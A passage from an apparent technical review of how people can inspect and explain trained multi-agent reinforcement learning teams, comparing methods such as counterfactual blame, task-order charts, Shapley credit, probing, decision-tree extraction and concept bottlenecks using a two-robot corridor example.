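They then split this effect in two. To measure the first part, they let everyone's later actions change as they would have after the override, but left out the override's own effect on the patient. This part accounted for 45.6% of the total, and the remaining 54.4% came from changes in the patient's condition. They suggest that the clinician should bear only 73.5% of the blame for not overriding, because the other 26.5% depended on how the AI would have responded, which a clinician may not be able to predict.

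Analysing agents one at a time does not give the same result as analysing them together. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have rescued a failed treatment. When they measured the effect through the clinician and the effect through the AI separately, the two did not add up to the joint effect, and the discrepancy reached 95%.

This is the best evidence here that effects pass through teammates in ways that matter, but it does not come from a CTDE team. The clinician and the AI both observe the full state. The figures also depend on an assumption about how chance events would have turned out after a different action, which recorded data alone can't confirm. An inspector with a simulator and all the policies can fairly easily predict what a team would do after a change by rerunning everything. It is harder to decide how much of the difference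 to attribute to each agent.

### How much there is to check

The best-known complexity results about teams concern finding a good joint policy. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compared this problem with its single-agent versions, for tasks with fewer steps than states:

| Who acts | Difficulty of finding the best policy | Time needed in the worst case |
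| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent that observes the full state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent that observes part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Exponential for known exact methods |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential |

NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a guessed solution in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any of these, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. A central controller that receives both robots' observations counts as one agent, so it belongs in the second row. The added difficulty in the third row therefore comes from separating the robots' information, not just from having two robots.

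The proof gives an idea of why. The environment picks two squares of a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could be part of one valid pattern. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so each choice has to fit all the choices the other might make.

According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), planning for a team is easier, though still NP-complete, if the agents' combined observations reveal the state and no agent affects another's movements or observations. The corridor robots don't meet the second condition, because they can block each other.

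An inspector, however, already has a joint policy and wants to know how it behaves. This is a different problem. If each agent has a limited number of memory settings, the 2014 paper by Bernstein and colleagues gives a direct way to calculate the policy's value. It needs one linear equation for every combination of a state and a memory setting for each agent:

number of equations = |S| × |M_1| × |M_2| × … × |M_n|

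Here |S| is the number of states and |M_i| is the number of memory settings of agent i. With 50 states and ten settings per robot, one robot needs 500 equations and two need 5,000. Five would need 5 million, even if the number of states stayed the same. The two-robot team needs as many equations as a central controller with the same total memory, which is 100 settings.

When a joint policy uses the complete history, the work of checking it grows with the number of possible observation sequences. Over ten steps, two robots with two possible observations each can together encounter 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences, while one robot can encounter 1,024. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman show that checking a fixed joint policy takes at most exponential time, which may still be too long but is much less than doubly exponential time.

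Checking a neural policy exactly is impractical even for one agent. Each of QMIX's StarCraft agents had a memory of 64 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, the memory would have 2⁶⁴ possible states, so in practice inspectors have to test a sample of situations.

Symmetry can reduce the work. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) studies teams with a few groups of interchangeable agents, where only the number of agents taking each action matters. If eight of 12 such agents take one action and four take another, all 495 ways to assign the actions have the same result. If each agent follows one of eight policies, the team has about 69 billion joint policies, but only 50,388 that differ in how many agents follow each policy. The computation needed to evaluate a joint policy then grows polynomially with the number of agents. This symmetry is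 missing in the corridor, where it matters which robot goes first.

Even a complete check covers only one training run. Another run may learn the opposite convention and send the east robot first. Retraining a central controller can also change its behaviour, but it replaces both robots' parts of the plan together. If developers retrain only one robot in a team, both robots may enter at once, or both may wait. The poor cross-play scores in Hanabi are strong evidence that separately trained policies can clash like this. It is reasonable to infer that an explanation of one team would mislead someone inspecting another, but those experiments did not test this.

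### Why a team might be easier to inspect

Decentralised execution also rules out many explanations. If only the west robot has a sensor in the loading bay, the state of the bay can't directly explain why the east robot waited. The bay could affect the east robot's decision only through something that robot observed, such as its partner's behaviour. In a central controller, any input from either robot can influence any command.

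Separate policies also allow simple experiments, such as replacing the west robot with a stationary dummy. If the east robot still waits for exactly five steps, it is not responding to its partner. A similar replacement test by Tessera and colleagues showed in one step how much the agents depended on each other's usual behaviour. Swapping one agent at a time can miss failures that appear only when two change, and a team of five has 32 combinations of original and replacement agents.

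Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, study one agent in isolation without removing the others. They place a virtual copy of it at many positions and record what its network outputs at each. The real agents can't detect the copy, so they don't react to it. In a chase between predators and prey, the resulting map showed that the prey had learned to steer towards lines equally far from the two nearest predators. Because the method deliberately leaves out the other agents' reactions, it can't predict what the whole group would do if an agent really were in one of those positions.

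Separate agents also have to coordinate through the world, where an observer can record them, whereas a central controller can coordinate its robots entirely inside its network. A camera above the corridor would show which robot entered first and which waited. Boggess and colleagues turned such records into summaries of who did which task and in what order, for teams of up to nine agents, and people who received the summaries answered questions about the team more accurately. But agents can behave alike without coordinating, as Berg and colleagues' false alarm shows.

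Good explanations for teams may also be lacking partly because few people have tried to produce them. Poupart and colleagues describe work on interpreting multi-agent systems as scarce, and argue that many tools for single networks can be applied to each agent in turn. These tools suit questions about one robot, such as which observation makes it stop, but explaining why the two robots don't collide requires looking at both together. None of the studies above compares how well people can inspect a single agent, a central controller and a CTDE team on the same task.

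### Teams that exchange readable messages

Language models can send each other messages about what they are doing. If the west robot sends "I'm going first, wait until I'm out", part of the plan is in writing and the east robot's reason for waiting is easy to find. A model's prompt is also a complete record of what it received, which makes it easier to track which model had which information. The models' written reasoning can also help. In the game with the cat, the dog and the light, it showed that two models had given the same signal opposite meanings.

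A message between agents is also an action, and training on a shared reward favours messages that lead to success, whether or not they give the sender's real reasons. Hanabi agents use hints as private signals, and two jointly trained language models could come to use an ordinary phrase the same way, though this is an argument by analogy. Poupart and colleagues warn that the models remain highly opaque, and suggest using interpretability tools to find which parts of a message influenced the receiver. For agents that invent their own code, they say an inspector may only be able to look for patterns and match similar messages.

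Even a clear transcript does not show how much a message mattered. In another experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model told two agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model then sent it to the green delivery point. But their method attributed none of the effect on the team's reward to the language model, because it measures each agent's contribution with the other agents' actions held fixed, and the language model could affect the environment only through those actions. By this measure, an agent that only sends messages never contributes anything, however closely its teammates follow its instructions.

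## Explaining a trained team

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained policy's behaviour that leaves the policy unchanged. Most methods for teams work from recordings. They condense many episodes into a short summary or estimate how much each agent contributed. Fewer examine the activity inside the agents' networks.

The corridor robots are a good test case because we already know the right explanation. The west robot enters at once, and the east robot waits five steps before entering.

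### Charts of who did what

Boggess and colleagues summarise a team by merging the agents' separate logs into one chart (a Hasse diagram), in which arrows lead from earlier tasks to later ones. Suppose robot 1 clears the stairs and then helps to rescue a victim. Robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps with the same rescue, while robot 3 removes an obstacle. The algorithm builds the chart in three steps:

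1. It gives every task one point and labels it with the robots that did it. The rescue appears in two logs, so its point carries both robots' names.
2. It draws an arrow between consecutive tasks in each log. Arrows therefore lead from the stairs and from the fire to the rescue.
3. It deletes any arrow that a longer chain of arrows makes redundant.

The finished chart shows that the stairs and the fire both came before the rescue. It doesn't show which of the two came first, because neither log contains that information. Boggess and colleagues prove that the chart never contradicts an agent's log and includes each agent's full list of tasks. Their proof covers one recorded episode, not what the team would do in another.

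The chart can order two robots' tasks only if a shared task links them. The corridor robots share no task, so their chart would contain two unconnected crossings. It would not show that the west robot goes first, which is the only thing that keeps them from colliding.

### Answering "when", "why not" and "what"

The same charts, collected over many episodes, can answer three kinds of question.

- "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?" The algorithm looks for the shortest logical rule that separates the points where they do so from all the others. Tasks with a known order become conditions that "must" hold, and tasks with an unknown order become conditions that "may" matter. Here the answer would be roughly that the robots must clear the stairs and put out the fire, and may need to remove the obstacle.
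- "Why don't they rescue the victim in this situation?" The algorithm compares the user's situation with successful episodes and lists what is missing, such as a fire that is still burning.
- "What do the robots do after clearing the stairs?" The rescue certainly follows. The fire and the obstacle may follow.

"Must" describes a pattern in the recordings. If robot 1 always clears the stairs first only because it starts beside them, the answer would still list the stairs as a requirement.

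Boggess and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds in which agents see only nearby squares. The agents rescue victims and fight fires, collect food, deliver items in a warehouse, or stand on pressure plates to open doors for one another. The CTDE teams learned with an algorithm that shares experience between agents. For comparison, the researchers applied a single-agent method to each agent and placed the resulting graphs side by side.

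| Domain | Agents and tasks | Points in one chart | Points in the separate graphs | Conditions in a "when" answer | Conditions using the separate graphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search and rescue | 9 and 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 certain, 2 possible | 54 |
| Food collection | 9 and 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 certain, 11 possible | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 and 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 certain, 153 possible | 267 |
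| Pressure plates | 7 and 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 certain, 3 possible | 20 |

The difference in size is partly because each chart covers one episode, while the separate graphs cover 100. In search and rescue, all 100 episodes produced different charts, so showing every one would take 800 points, more than the 534 in the separate graphs. The warehouse answer is accurate but nearly useless, since an operator can do little with 153 conditions that may matter. The robots work so independently that their logs don't reveal the order of their tasks.

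Two user studies compared the methods. In the first, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to, and whether one task had to come before another. The study presented the charts as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules, limited to the three most frequent plans. Participants got an average of 4.25 of six questions right with the charts, compared with 3.1 with the separate graphs. Although they learned their scores before rating the summaries, they rated the charts significantly higher than the graphs on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

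In the second study, 21 people used the explanations to answer questions about a search-and-rescue team. They did significantly better with the new explanations on all three kinds of question, and rated them higher on all seven qualities. Some of this advantage probably comes from the test itself, because a sample question offers "maybe" as an answer and only the new explanations mention possible conditions. The sample questions also include an instruction to answer based on the explanation, so the study measures how well people understand an explanation rather than how well it matches the policy.

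### A script that can replace the team

Another way to check a summary is to run it. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) turns recordings of a trained team into a timed script and has the agents follow the script instead of their policies.

One method for explaining a trained team starts with 1,000 episodes played by a QMIX team. It records which agent took which action at which step and whether the team succeeded, but not what the agents observed. A memory network then groups similar events and similar episodes. In a task where three agents balance a ball on a platform, the network reduced 99,964 recorded events to 3,883 patterns and 59 typical episodes. The method averages the actions within short time windows, drops any action that fewer than two agents take, and merges repeats.

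For four tanks in a StarCraft battle, the result is short enough to read at a glance:

| Steps | Action | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Move west | Keep away from the enemies |
| 4–6 | Move north and south | Spread out |
| 7–9 | Move west | Keep away again |
| 10–12 | Move east | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Concentrate fire |

The researchers ran this script, and altered versions of it, for ten sets of 1,000 battles each:

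| What the tanks followed | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| The QMIX policy | 93.7% |
| The extracted script | 93.2% |
| The script with a different move at step 4 | 88.1% |
| The script with a different move at step 8 | 69.9% |
| The script without spreading out | 19.8% |

The script had a win rate of 93.2% and kept 99.5% of QMIX's performance. The paper's abstract describes it as keeping 93% of the original performance, but that figure is the win rate.

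The altered scripts are good evidence that spreading out matters in this battle. The main result is weaker evidence about the policy, because a script can win without choosing actions the way the policy does. This battle varies little between episodes, and Ellis and colleagues had already found that teams can win several StarCraft battles without observing anything. If the enemies approached from another side, the QMIX tanks might respond, while the script would still send them west. Wai and colleagues report no such test, and no win rates for scripts in the two tasks with random object positions. They leave adding information about the agents' situation to future work.

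Dropping actions that only one agent takes also removes a common form of teamwork. In the corridor, one robot drives while the other waits, so a threshold of two agents would leave both actions out of the script.

Wai and colleagues also asked 31 people to watch ten episodes, first without explanations and then with them. Median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. Viewers also rated whether the explanation contained accurate information, but they could check it only against the video, not against the policy. The study didn't include a deliberately wrong explanation, so we can't tell whether viewers would have noticed one.

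### Dividing up the credit

An inspector can measure Shapley values by removing agents in a simulator, but the results reveal little about how the agents coordinate. Suppose each corridor robot earns 5 points for delivering its parcel. If either robot is absent, the other still crosses and earns 5. Together they earn 10. The west robot's Shapley value is

½ × (5 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 5) = 5

where the first bracket is what it adds when it joins first, and the second is what it adds when its partner is already there. The east robot also gets 5. Very different teams produce the same result:

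| Team | First robot alone | Second robot alone | Both | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One corridor, west robot first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| One corridor, east robot first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| Two separate corridors | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| One crate that takes two robots to lift | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 |

The solo scores do show that the crate needs both robots. They can't distinguish the first three teams, because removing a robot also removes the need to coordinate with it. But a robot from the first team could collide with one from the second if the two were paired.

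Counterfactual importance methods keep the agent in the team and change its actions at particular steps. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends a single-agent version of this idea to teams. Each agent gets an extra network that decides when to replace its action with a random one. A step is critical if random actions there sharply reduce the reward, and unimportant if the reward barely changes.

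We would learn more about the corridor from this than from Shapley values. If the team loses all 10 points in a collision, making the east robot choose at random between waiting and entering on the first step lowers the score by 5 points on average. The same change has very little effect once the corridor is clear, so the method would identify the waiting period as critical. But it would give the same result whether the robot watches its partner or counts to five.

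Testing one agent at a time can also miss the importance of agents that back each other up. If two robots hold a door open and either could do it alone, randomising one robot's actions changes nothing. Both robots look unimportant, although the team needs at least one of them. Shapley values handle this case better by giving each robot half the credit.

*MAGIC-MASK* trains the agents' policies alongside the extra networks and lets agents share what they find, so it is not strictly a post-hoc method. Its explanation describes a team that the method helped to shape. The paper is also unclear about which steps are critical. It describes the steps with random actions as unimportant, but its algorithm shares those same steps between agents as critical.

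### Making a teammate more certain

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure contribution without using rewards at all. They ask whether an agent's action makes its teammates surer of what to do next. The certainty of teammate j is

log |A_j| − H(π_j)

where |A_j| is the number of actions it can choose from and H is the entropy of its policy, which is highest when all those actions are equally likely. Suppose a teammate is undecided between two actions, with a probability of 0.5 for each. Then another agent opens a gate, and the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1. Measured in bits, the entropy falls from 1 to about 0.47, so the agent that opened the gate gets a credit of 0.53.

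When several agents act at once, the method separates their effects by applying the actions they have already chosen one at a time, in a random order. After each action, it checks how the policies of the agents still to move have changed. An agent's score is the average of these changes over many steps and orders. A variant measures whether the agents would make similar choices in each other's positions.

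In a food-collection task where all agents must surround the same apple, the measure worked much as intended. One agent moved below an apple, which made its teammates more certain where to go and raised the critic's estimates of future reward. Over 500 episodes, agents generally increased both their teammates' certainty and their estimated reward.

An agent's certainty and its prospects can also move in opposite directions. In a game of tag, approaching predators worsened the prey's prospects but made it more certain, presumably because fleeing was the only sensible option left. Predators did better when they kept their own options open. In simulated football, the scores highlighted the moments around individual goals, but when averaged over 50 matches, they showed no player noticeably affecting the ball player's certainty. A user therefore needs to know the task well to decide whether greater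 certainty is good.

The method would give the west corridor robot no credit for entering first, because the east robot can't see it enter and so doesn't change its policy. Selmonaj and colleagues assume that agents see the full state, and they acknowledge that hidden effects can make the scores less accurate. The certainty score also requires policies that choose actions probabilistically. A deployed QMIX agent always takes the action with the highest utility, so its certainty never changes.

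### Looking inside the networks

Recordings alone may not reveal why the east robot waits. Four kinds of tool use the network itself:

- Attribution scores each input by how much it influenced an output.
- Probing trains a simple classifier to read some fact, such as a partner's position, from a network's internal activity.
- Activation patching copies activity from one run into another and checks whether the action changes.
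- A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has a meaning that people can recognise.

Poupart and colleagues propose many uses for such tools in teams. Developers could apply probes during training to see when a swarm gains or loses an ability. They could group agents into sub-teams by dividing the weights of QMIX's mixing network, or by comparing features from sparse autoencoders. They could also adjust the agents' internal activity to make them more cooperative, or to send them to different sites. The paper contains no experiments of its own, and it warns that attribution maps and similar methods can produce convincing illusions and often have little predictive power.

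#### Attribution

Mi and colleagues have since tested attribution on groups of agents. They used SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a network's inputs instead of to agents. In their predator-prey chase, the position of the nearest predator had the most influence on how prey turned. The agents' observations had little influence on their acceleration.

The researchers then retrained the prey without certain inputs. The prey still moved as a group without their neighbours' orientations, but not without relative positions. Retraining shows which information prey need to learn the behaviour, but it is less direct evidence about the original policy, because a retrained network may solve the problem differently. A separate test kept the original policy but fixed acceleration at its maximum. The prey still formed compact groups, which supports the finding that acceleration matters little.

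The scores were also clearly flawed, because they differed for horizontal and vertical distances to a predator even though the environment has no preferred direction. Mi and colleagues suspect this happened because the recorded movements were biased towards some directions.

In their other task, robots trained with MADDPG cooperate to fill a target shape. They mapped the critic's estimates instead of the robots' actions. The highest values were in the empty centre at first and moved to the edge as the centre filled up. These maps describe only the critic, which the deployed robots do not use.

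#### Probing and intervention

Jeon, Kim and colleagues studied simulated cars that each observe only part of the traffic in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). Each car has to anticipate what the others will do, although the cars are not a team with a shared reward. The researchers divided the area around a car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They compared these probes with ones that read the raw inputs, since a probe may succeed just because the answer is easy to work out from what the car sees.

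The reinforcement-learning policy covered 99% of the distance to its goals on average. Before its rare collisions, however, the signal for the other vehicle became strong mainly in the last ten steps (about one second), which was too late. The policy's high scores did not reflect this late detection.

Jeon and colleagues then changed the network's internal prediction of where another vehicle would go. The car's own plan, as read by a second probe, changed in 37 of 58 cases. This is stronger evidence than probing alone, because it shows that the plan depends on the prediction. But they measured the decoded plan, not how the car then drove.

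The corridor shows why the intervention matters. A probe could probably use the east robot's memory to predict whether the west robot had finished crossing. The robot counts steps, and the crossing nearly always takes five, so a probe that reads the step count would usually be right. An inspector might wrongly conclude that the robot keeps track of its partner. There are two ways to find out:

- Slow down the west robot. If the probe still reports a clear corridor after five steps, it has found a clock.
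- Copy the east robot's memory from the fifth step into the start of a new run. If the robot enters at once, the memory controls when it goes.

No study described here uses activation patching in this way on an ordinary CTDE team. The closest result comes from *Escaping Local Views* (2026), whose StarCraft agents are designed to be readable, with built-in slots for concepts. Switching off either of two slots cut the win rate from 100% to 0%, and switching off either of two others cut it to 10%, with ten battles for each change. The team clearly depends on these slots, but this doesn't establish what they stand for, since switching off a slot may also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to its meaning.

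#### Sparse autoencoders and links between networks

The evidence on sparse autoencoders is less directly related to CTDE. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to search the training records of language models that play the negotiation game Diplomacy. It looks for patterns in what the models wrote and did, not in their internal activity.

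These tools normally examine one network at a time. Berg and colleagues use a measure that covers several at once and finds groups by cutting the weakest links between the networks' activity. The result depends heavily on the agents' inputs. When independently trained agents received the same inputs, the measure found clear groups among them, even though they had never interacted. Giving each agent its own random input removed this false signal. That is easy in an experiment but harder in a deployed team, whose members often react to the same events.

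The measure was also tested on a small language model that read descriptions of four people. When the text assigned people to teams but described them working with someone from the other team, the measure grouped them by team label every time. A monitor that relied on this measure could therefore miss cooperation between members of different official teams.

### Clear explanations and faithful ones

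People can find an explanation clear and useful even if it is wrong about the policy. The correct explanation is that the east robot waits five steps, but people may be more satisfied to hear that it waits until the corridor is clear, because that gives a sensible reason. High ratings therefore don't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches how the policy works.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns logical rules from agents' recorded behaviour and calculates an "activation rate", which measures how well the rules correspond to what the agents did. It also compares the rules of different agents to see whether their policies are becoming more alike. The tests include a cooperative warehouse.

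A high activation rate can still be misleading, because the rules can contain only features the user has defined. If the user defines "corridor clear" but no step counter, the algorithm can't express the east robot's real rule, and the wrong rule would fit all the ordinary recordings.

*CausalXRL* (2026) builds a simplified cause-and-effect model from 200 recorded episodes, in tests that include two multi-agent games. It states that the model is meant to predict the policy's behaviour in such recordings, not to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

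*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three tests of faithfulness and shows that no two of them always rank explanations in the same order. It attributes such differences to which comparisons a test makes, how it scores each one and how it combines the scores.

The choice of comparisons alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose we judge two imperfect explanations by how far they misjudge the east robot's waiting time, which is always five steps:

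| Explanation | Error when the west robot takes five steps | Error when the west robot takes eight steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It waits until the corridor is clear | 0 | 3 |
| It waits four steps | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary runs, "waits until the corridor is clear" looks like a perfect explanation of the east robot's behaviour. When the west robot is slow, "waits four steps" is more accurate, and it is also closer to what the east robot does. More recordings of ordinary runs would not show which explanation is better, so the inspector has to slow the west robot down and watch the east robot.

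## Policies designed to be readable

An explanation produced after training can be clear but wrong about the policy. Some researchers try to avoid this by building the team from parts that people can read. Decision trees replace each agent's whole network. Additive value models change only the mixing network, which a deployed team doesn't use. Concept bottlenecks keep the network but force its decisions through a small set of quantities that should each have a recognisable meaning.

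### Decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the observation. The east corridor robot would need only one test, whether five steps have passed. If they have, it enters, and otherwise it waits. Anyone who read this tree would see that the robot never checks on its partner, which recordings of ordinary runs can't show.

VIPER, a single-agent method, trains a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. The current tree plays some episodes, and the network labels each situation with the action it would have taken. The next tree learns from all the labelled situations so far, with more weight on those where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. Having the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would rarely reach.

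*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended this to teams in two ways. The simpler algorithm, IVIPER, fits each agent's tree separately while the teammates keep using their networks. This can break coordination, because a small tree can't copy everything its network does, and separate fitting does nothing to make the trees fail in the same situations. Suppose two trees each copy their network correctly in 80% of situations. The pair acts as the networks would 80% of the time if both trees fail in the same situations, but only 60% of the time if they fail in different ones.

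MAVIPER grows the trees together:

1. All the trees play as a team, and the networks label the situations that come up.
2. For each agent, the algorithm favours situations where that agent's worst action would do the most damage, averaged over what the others might do.
3. It adds one level of questions to each tree in turn.
4. Before choosing a question, it predicts which agents' finished trees will get each situation right. It drops the situations that too few of them will get right.

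Each tree therefore spends its few questions on situations that the whole team can handle. After training, it needs only its own agent's observation.

The clearest result comes from a game in which two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary looks for the real one without knowing which it is. With trees of depth 4 and a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with 33% for IVIPER's. The trees show that MAVIPER did better because its defenders usually split up, with each tree's tests mostly concerning a different target. The tests in both of IVIPER's trees mostly concerned the real target, which left the other uncovered and could reveal to the adversary which was real.

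In a task where three agents spread out over three targets, MAVIPER also beat IVIPER at every depth. In a chase between predators and prey, it was significantly better in only two of the settings.

Milani and colleagues treat small trees as readable by definition and did not test them on people. Their trees could have a depth of up to 6, and so up to 64 endings each. Three trees of that size have 64³ = 262,144 combinations of endings, although many could never occur together. A person could follow any one tree and still not know what the team will do. The trees also don't show why defender 1 covers target 2, because that division of labour came from how the algorithm grew them.

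Later papers criticise both algorithms. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) describes IVIPER as fast but uncoordinated and MAVIPER as coordinated but computationally inefficient. *RGMDT* (2024), which proposes another way to extract trees, objects that MAVIPER is a heuristic with no performance guarantee.

### Additive value models

Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, leave the agents' networks alone and make the mixing network readable. Their Q_tot has one term for each agent and one for each pair:

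Q_tot = f_0(s) + Σ α_i f_i(Q_i) + Σ α_ij f_ij(Q_i, Q_j)

Each f_i and f_ij is a very small network whose output never falls when a utility rises. The credits α are positive and depend on the global state and the agents' histories. Q_tot is therefore monotonic, as in QMIX. We can draw each single-agent term as a curve and each pair term as a heat map, because they depend on only one or two utilities. The model has six terms for three agents and 55 for ten.

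Adding terms for groups of three improved performance further in the tests. Liu and colleagues still stopped at pairs because larger terms are harder to draw, giving up some performance for readability.

Their evidence for readability consists mostly of example pictures. One comes from level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents can eat a food item only if their combined levels are high enough. Two agents had individual credits of 0.02 and 0.03 but a joint credit of 0.10, which the researchers interpret as learned cooperation. In a StarCraft battle of 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots, a unit that was kiting the enemy had a high contribution of 1.089. Over many battles, however, the unit in that role had mostly negative contributions, perhaps because it tended to die early. An inspector could therefore judge the unit vital or a burden depending on which picture they saw.

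The researchers also trained the team ten times and got similar curves each time. This is good evidence that the curves aren't an accident of one run, but they could still be misleading, because the same total can be divided differently between single-agent and pair terms. Suppose two agents each have a utility of 4. If each agent contributes 4 and the pair contributes nothing, Q_tot is 8. It is also 8 if each agent contributes 2 and the pair contributes half of each utility, or 4 in total. The first division suggests that the agents work separately, while the second suggests that half of the value comes from cooperation, and the formula alone gives no reason to prefer either.

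NA²Q also produces masks meant to highlight the parts of each agent's observation that matter for its decision. A separate network learns these masks by keeping as little of the observation as possible while still being able to rebuild the full observation. The agent doesn't use the mask to choose its action, so the mask could highlight a food item that had no effect on the choice.

The readable formula describes how training valued the team's actions. The deployed agents are still recurrent networks with a 64-number memory, just like QMIX's.

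### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes a network estimate a set of named quantities first, and then choose its output from those estimates alone. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, applied the idea to agents' policies:

observation → concept estimates → action

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis that includes this work, describes the method in detail. The simulator supplies the true value of every concept during training, and the loss combines the usual reinforcement-learning loss with the errors in the estimates:

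L = L_RL + λ L_concepts

In a cooking game, two agents bring tomatoes to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it. The concepts include each agent's position and orientation, what it is carrying, and how far the soup has cooked. The researchers trained ten policies with λ = 0.1, using PPO without centralised training, so the results concern cooperative teams in general rather than CTDE.

The bottleneck lets an inspector overwrite one estimate, for example with zero, and see what happens to the reward. The researchers used this in several ways:

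- To detect coordination, they overwrote everything an agent estimated about its teammate. In a kitchen with two full sets of equipment, one team had divided the work between fetching tomatoes and delivering soup, and its reward collapsed. In another team, each agent cooked on its own side, and the reward hardly changed.
- To find out what the coordination relied on, they overwrote one concept at a time. Only the teammate's orientation mattered. The result held when the replacement values came from real episodes, so unfamiliar inputs don't explain it. In teams trained without orientation as a concept, coordination relied on whether the teammate was carrying soup.
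- To find lazy agents, they overwrote what an agent estimated about itself. This made no difference for an agent that never moved. It caused a small drop for a pair in which only one agent was productive but both shared a workspace, and a large drop when both agents contributed.

These tests use interventions, and they gave the inspector information that the reward alone could not. But they detect only coordination that depends on what an agent currently observes. The corridor robots would fail the first test because they coordinate through a convention, and neither uses any information about the other. Overwriting their estimates of each other would change nothing. A robot that delivers its parcel by replaying a fixed list of actions might even look lazy, since it doesn't need to know its own position.

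*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested whether concepts affect behaviour as their names suggest, in games of tag between small teams. Forcing the "range" concept to 1 made an agent far more likely to try to tag an opponent, and making teammates share a "target" lowered their win rate, both as expected. It is harder to explain why, as the researchers intervened on fewer concepts, the win rate fell below its level with no interventions. The policy may have adapted to its own estimation errors, so that correcting only some of them gave it an unfamiliar combination of concept values.

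*Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) puts the bottleneck in the mixing network instead. Its method, CMQ, combines the utilities through 16 learned concepts, each with a probability of being active in the current global state. Ge and colleagues describe how an expert could correct a wrong concept after training. But each agent would still take the action with its own highest utility, so the correction would change Q_tot but not the team's behaviour. Their evidence for readability is a heat map of one randomly chosen concept and some cluster plots.

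### Escaping Local Views: learned concepts and a shared context

*Escaping Local Views*, from September 2026, puts learned concepts inside the agents themselves. Nobody names the concepts in advance. At each step, an agent computes its utilities as follows:

1. A recurrent network summarises the local history in 64 numbers.
2. The network fills 16 concept slots from this summary. Each slot k has two descriptions of 16 numbers, one for "present" (c_k⁺) and one for "absent" (c_k⁻), and blends them using a probability p_k:

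 c_k = p_k c_k⁺ + (1 − p_k) c_k⁻

3. Another network takes the slots of all the agents and produces a shared context z, which is 32 numbers long.
4. Each slot gets a first-order weight α_k, which depends on how well it matches the context. It also gets a second-order weight β_k, which depends on how well it matches the context in combination with each of the teammates' slots. Each set of weights adds up to 1.
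5. A linear layer turns the weighted sum of the slots, Σ (α_k + β_k) c_k, into one utility per action.

An ordinary QMIX or VDN mixing network then combines the utilities during training. The total loss adds three terms to the usual Q-learning error:

L = L_TD + 0.1 L_state + 0.1 L_obs + 0.05 L_next

The first extra term trains the context to reconstruct the global state. The second trains the slots to reconstruct the agent's own observation, and the third trains a small network to predict the next step's slots. When that prediction is poor, the agents receive a bonus reward for reaching an unfamiliar situation.

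The method did at least as well as QMIX and VDN throughout. In SMAC, it won more than 90% of battles that pitted 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots. With VDN's plain sum as the mixer, it reached high win rates in two very hard battles where ordinary VDN stayed near 0%. It also had the highest win rates in all the SMACv2 scenarios, with the biggest leads in ten-against-ten battles. In level-based foraging, it did better than QMIX.

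Some of the performance comes from the bonus reward rather than the concepts. Without it, performance dropped sharply in the battle against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots. Cutting the slots from 16 to 8 also lowered performance in that battle, so harder tasks needed more concepts, which gives an inspector more to read.

### Does the team have to communicate?

The method as described requires agents to communicate during execution. The paper says that the context at execution depends only on concepts, but these are the concepts of every agent. The pseudocode in its appendix confirms that the agents' concepts go into the context, and the context into the utilities, before each agent acts. The second-order weights also need the teammates' slots.

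Another appendix describes the evaluation as "decentralized greedy action selection". Each agent does pick the action with its own highest utility, but that utility already contains information from its teammates. With 16 slots of 16 numbers, each agent would have to send out 256 numbers before every action. A simulator can supply these without a communication link, but robots that can't communicate could not run the method, and it does not meet the strict definition of CTDE.

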